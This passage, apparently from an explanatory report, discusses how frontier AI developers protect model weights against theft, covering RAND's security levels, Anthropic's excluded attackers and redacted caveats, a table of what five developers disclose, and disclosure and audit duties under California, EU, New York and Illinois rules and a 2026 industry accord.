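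To get near the top of this scale, a developer would have to change how its researchers and programs reach the weights. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and letting programs use the weights only through a small, hardened interface. It also recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory unreadable to whoever runs the machine. For the fifth level, RAND proposes physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights.

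These measures also make code review easier. If an inference engine of a million lines can read the weights, a reviewer has to check every line. If the engine can only send requests to a separate program of 5,000 lines that holds the weights, a company can assign several reviewers to each change to that program. The sizes are invented, but they show why it helps to combine hardened interfaces with change control.

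RAND judged that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out more concrete requirements for networks, hardware, staff and suppliers. Much of what they cover has to be designed into a data center from the beginning, so a developer that waits until it needs the fifth level may be years too late.

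RAND's security scale has become a common reference. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on a model's dangerous capabilities. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic's rewritten policy recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. But RAND doesn't certify anyone, so a company's claim to meet level 3 is its own judgment unless an outsider has tested it.

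### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry than it says it can do now. Its February 2026 risk report excludes three groups from the attackers its current standard should stop: state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders, who can get access to systems that process the weights. According to ai.rud.is, the August report keeps the exclusions for insiders and top state attackers.

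The same report gives three reasons why protecting the weights is getting harder. Anthropic is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity. Attackers' tools improve as the models do. And as the company blocks other ways of copying or misusing a model, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic activated the standard later that month. A company can meet a standard by improving its controls or by shortening the list of attackers they must stop, so an assessor should compare the definitions as well as the results. Outsiders can make this comparison only because Anthropic published the change in its changelog.

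Redactions are a second problem because a reader can't tell whether a hidden caveat is small, such as a planned outage of one tool, or makes the control nearly useless. The February report lists ten controls, and the entry for two-party approval carries a note that Anthropic has removed some content for public safety. The August report hides caveats on six of the ten. There is a sound reason to redact, since a list of weak controls would help a thief.

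An outside reviewer who reads the full text can solve this without helping attackers. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of an Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public one, but that review covered automated research, not the security of the weights.

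Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now describes how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has been able to request such a review. thezvi notes that it didn't request one for the August report. A reviewer could help a great deal by publishing one sentence on whether any of the six hidden caveats would let a single person reach the weights.

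### What five developers publish

The next table compares what developers disclose, mainly in their safety frameworks and the engineering documents described earlier. "Stated" means the company says it has the control, and "externally tested" would mean an outsider had tested it and published the result. "Not disclosed" means these documents don't describe the control. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on frameworks from 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

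| Developer | Access | Review | Signing | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stated: two-party approval for weights | Stated: signed commits, additional reviews for some changes | Stated: signature verification in the build pipeline | Stated: first release to small groups |
| OpenAI | Stated: multi-party approval for weights | Stated: multi-party approval for research infrastructure | Not disclosed for data-center software | Stated: promised improvements to phased rollout after the 2024 outage |
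| Google DeepMind | Stated: RAND levels as goals, and Google's general limits on manual access | Stated for most Google code, with exemptions for some machine learning | Stated for Google's services | Stated for Google's cloud and networks |
| Meta | Stated in general terms: small teams for the riskiest models | Stated for Meta's code in general | Not disclosed | Stated for Meta's services in general |
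| xAI | Stated only as a goal: prevent theft by non-state attackers | Stated for Grok's prompts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

No entry qualifies as externally tested. Certificates don't count because the auditors' detailed findings aren't public. The review of Amazon's Nitro design is closer to what a reader needs, but it covers a cloud provider's hosts rather than a frontier AI developer's.

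The table shows how much each company has disclosed, not how secure it is. xAI may have good controls that it hasn't described, and Anthropic's weaknesses are easier to list partly because it publishes more of them. Google describes its mechanisms in the most detail, but a customer still has to ask whether they apply to the servers that run its AI models.

### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI are beginning to require some of this disclosure. Most require developers to describe their controls, which is much easier than having an outsider test them.

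| Rule | Date | Duty to describe controls | Duty to have them tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, including security for unreleased weights | None; the framework must describe the use of outside assessors |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and reports that cover security | The code includes outside security reviews where needed |
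| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety practices and report serious incidents | Mainly a disclosure law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Give auditors the evidence they need | Outside audits |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls | Voluntary outside auditor |

California's law puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A vague promise therefore carries less legal risk than an exact one, because "we restrict access to weights" is hard to disprove,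 while a single exception could make "two people approve every request" false.

Developers may redact these frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The duty to report incidents also has a gap, because unauthorized access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Under that heading, a developer might not have to report a theft that causes neither.

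Anthropic (2026) lists a *Frontier Compliance Framework* beside its scaling policy, and says in its February risk report that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. An assessor should read both the framework and the scaling policy, because a promise in the voluntary policy may not appear in the legal document. Such a document isn't difficult to write, since METR (2025) offers a free example for a hypothetical developer, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, drawn mainly from the EU code.

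In the EU, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

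The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Its information requests that month are a form of disclosure, because the answers come from the company. Such requests can produce internal records that customers would never see, and a company risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which could come closer to a real test.

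New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It will add another set of public descriptions and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028. Auditors who can sample software changes and try to break a rule will learn whether a company's framework describes its real systems. If they only compare the company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass.

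In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI development. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that appoints a friendly auditor with a narrow assignment breaks no law. Customers can ask each company who its auditor is, whether the assignment includes the systems that hold model weights, and whether the auditor may attempt an unapproved change to those systems.
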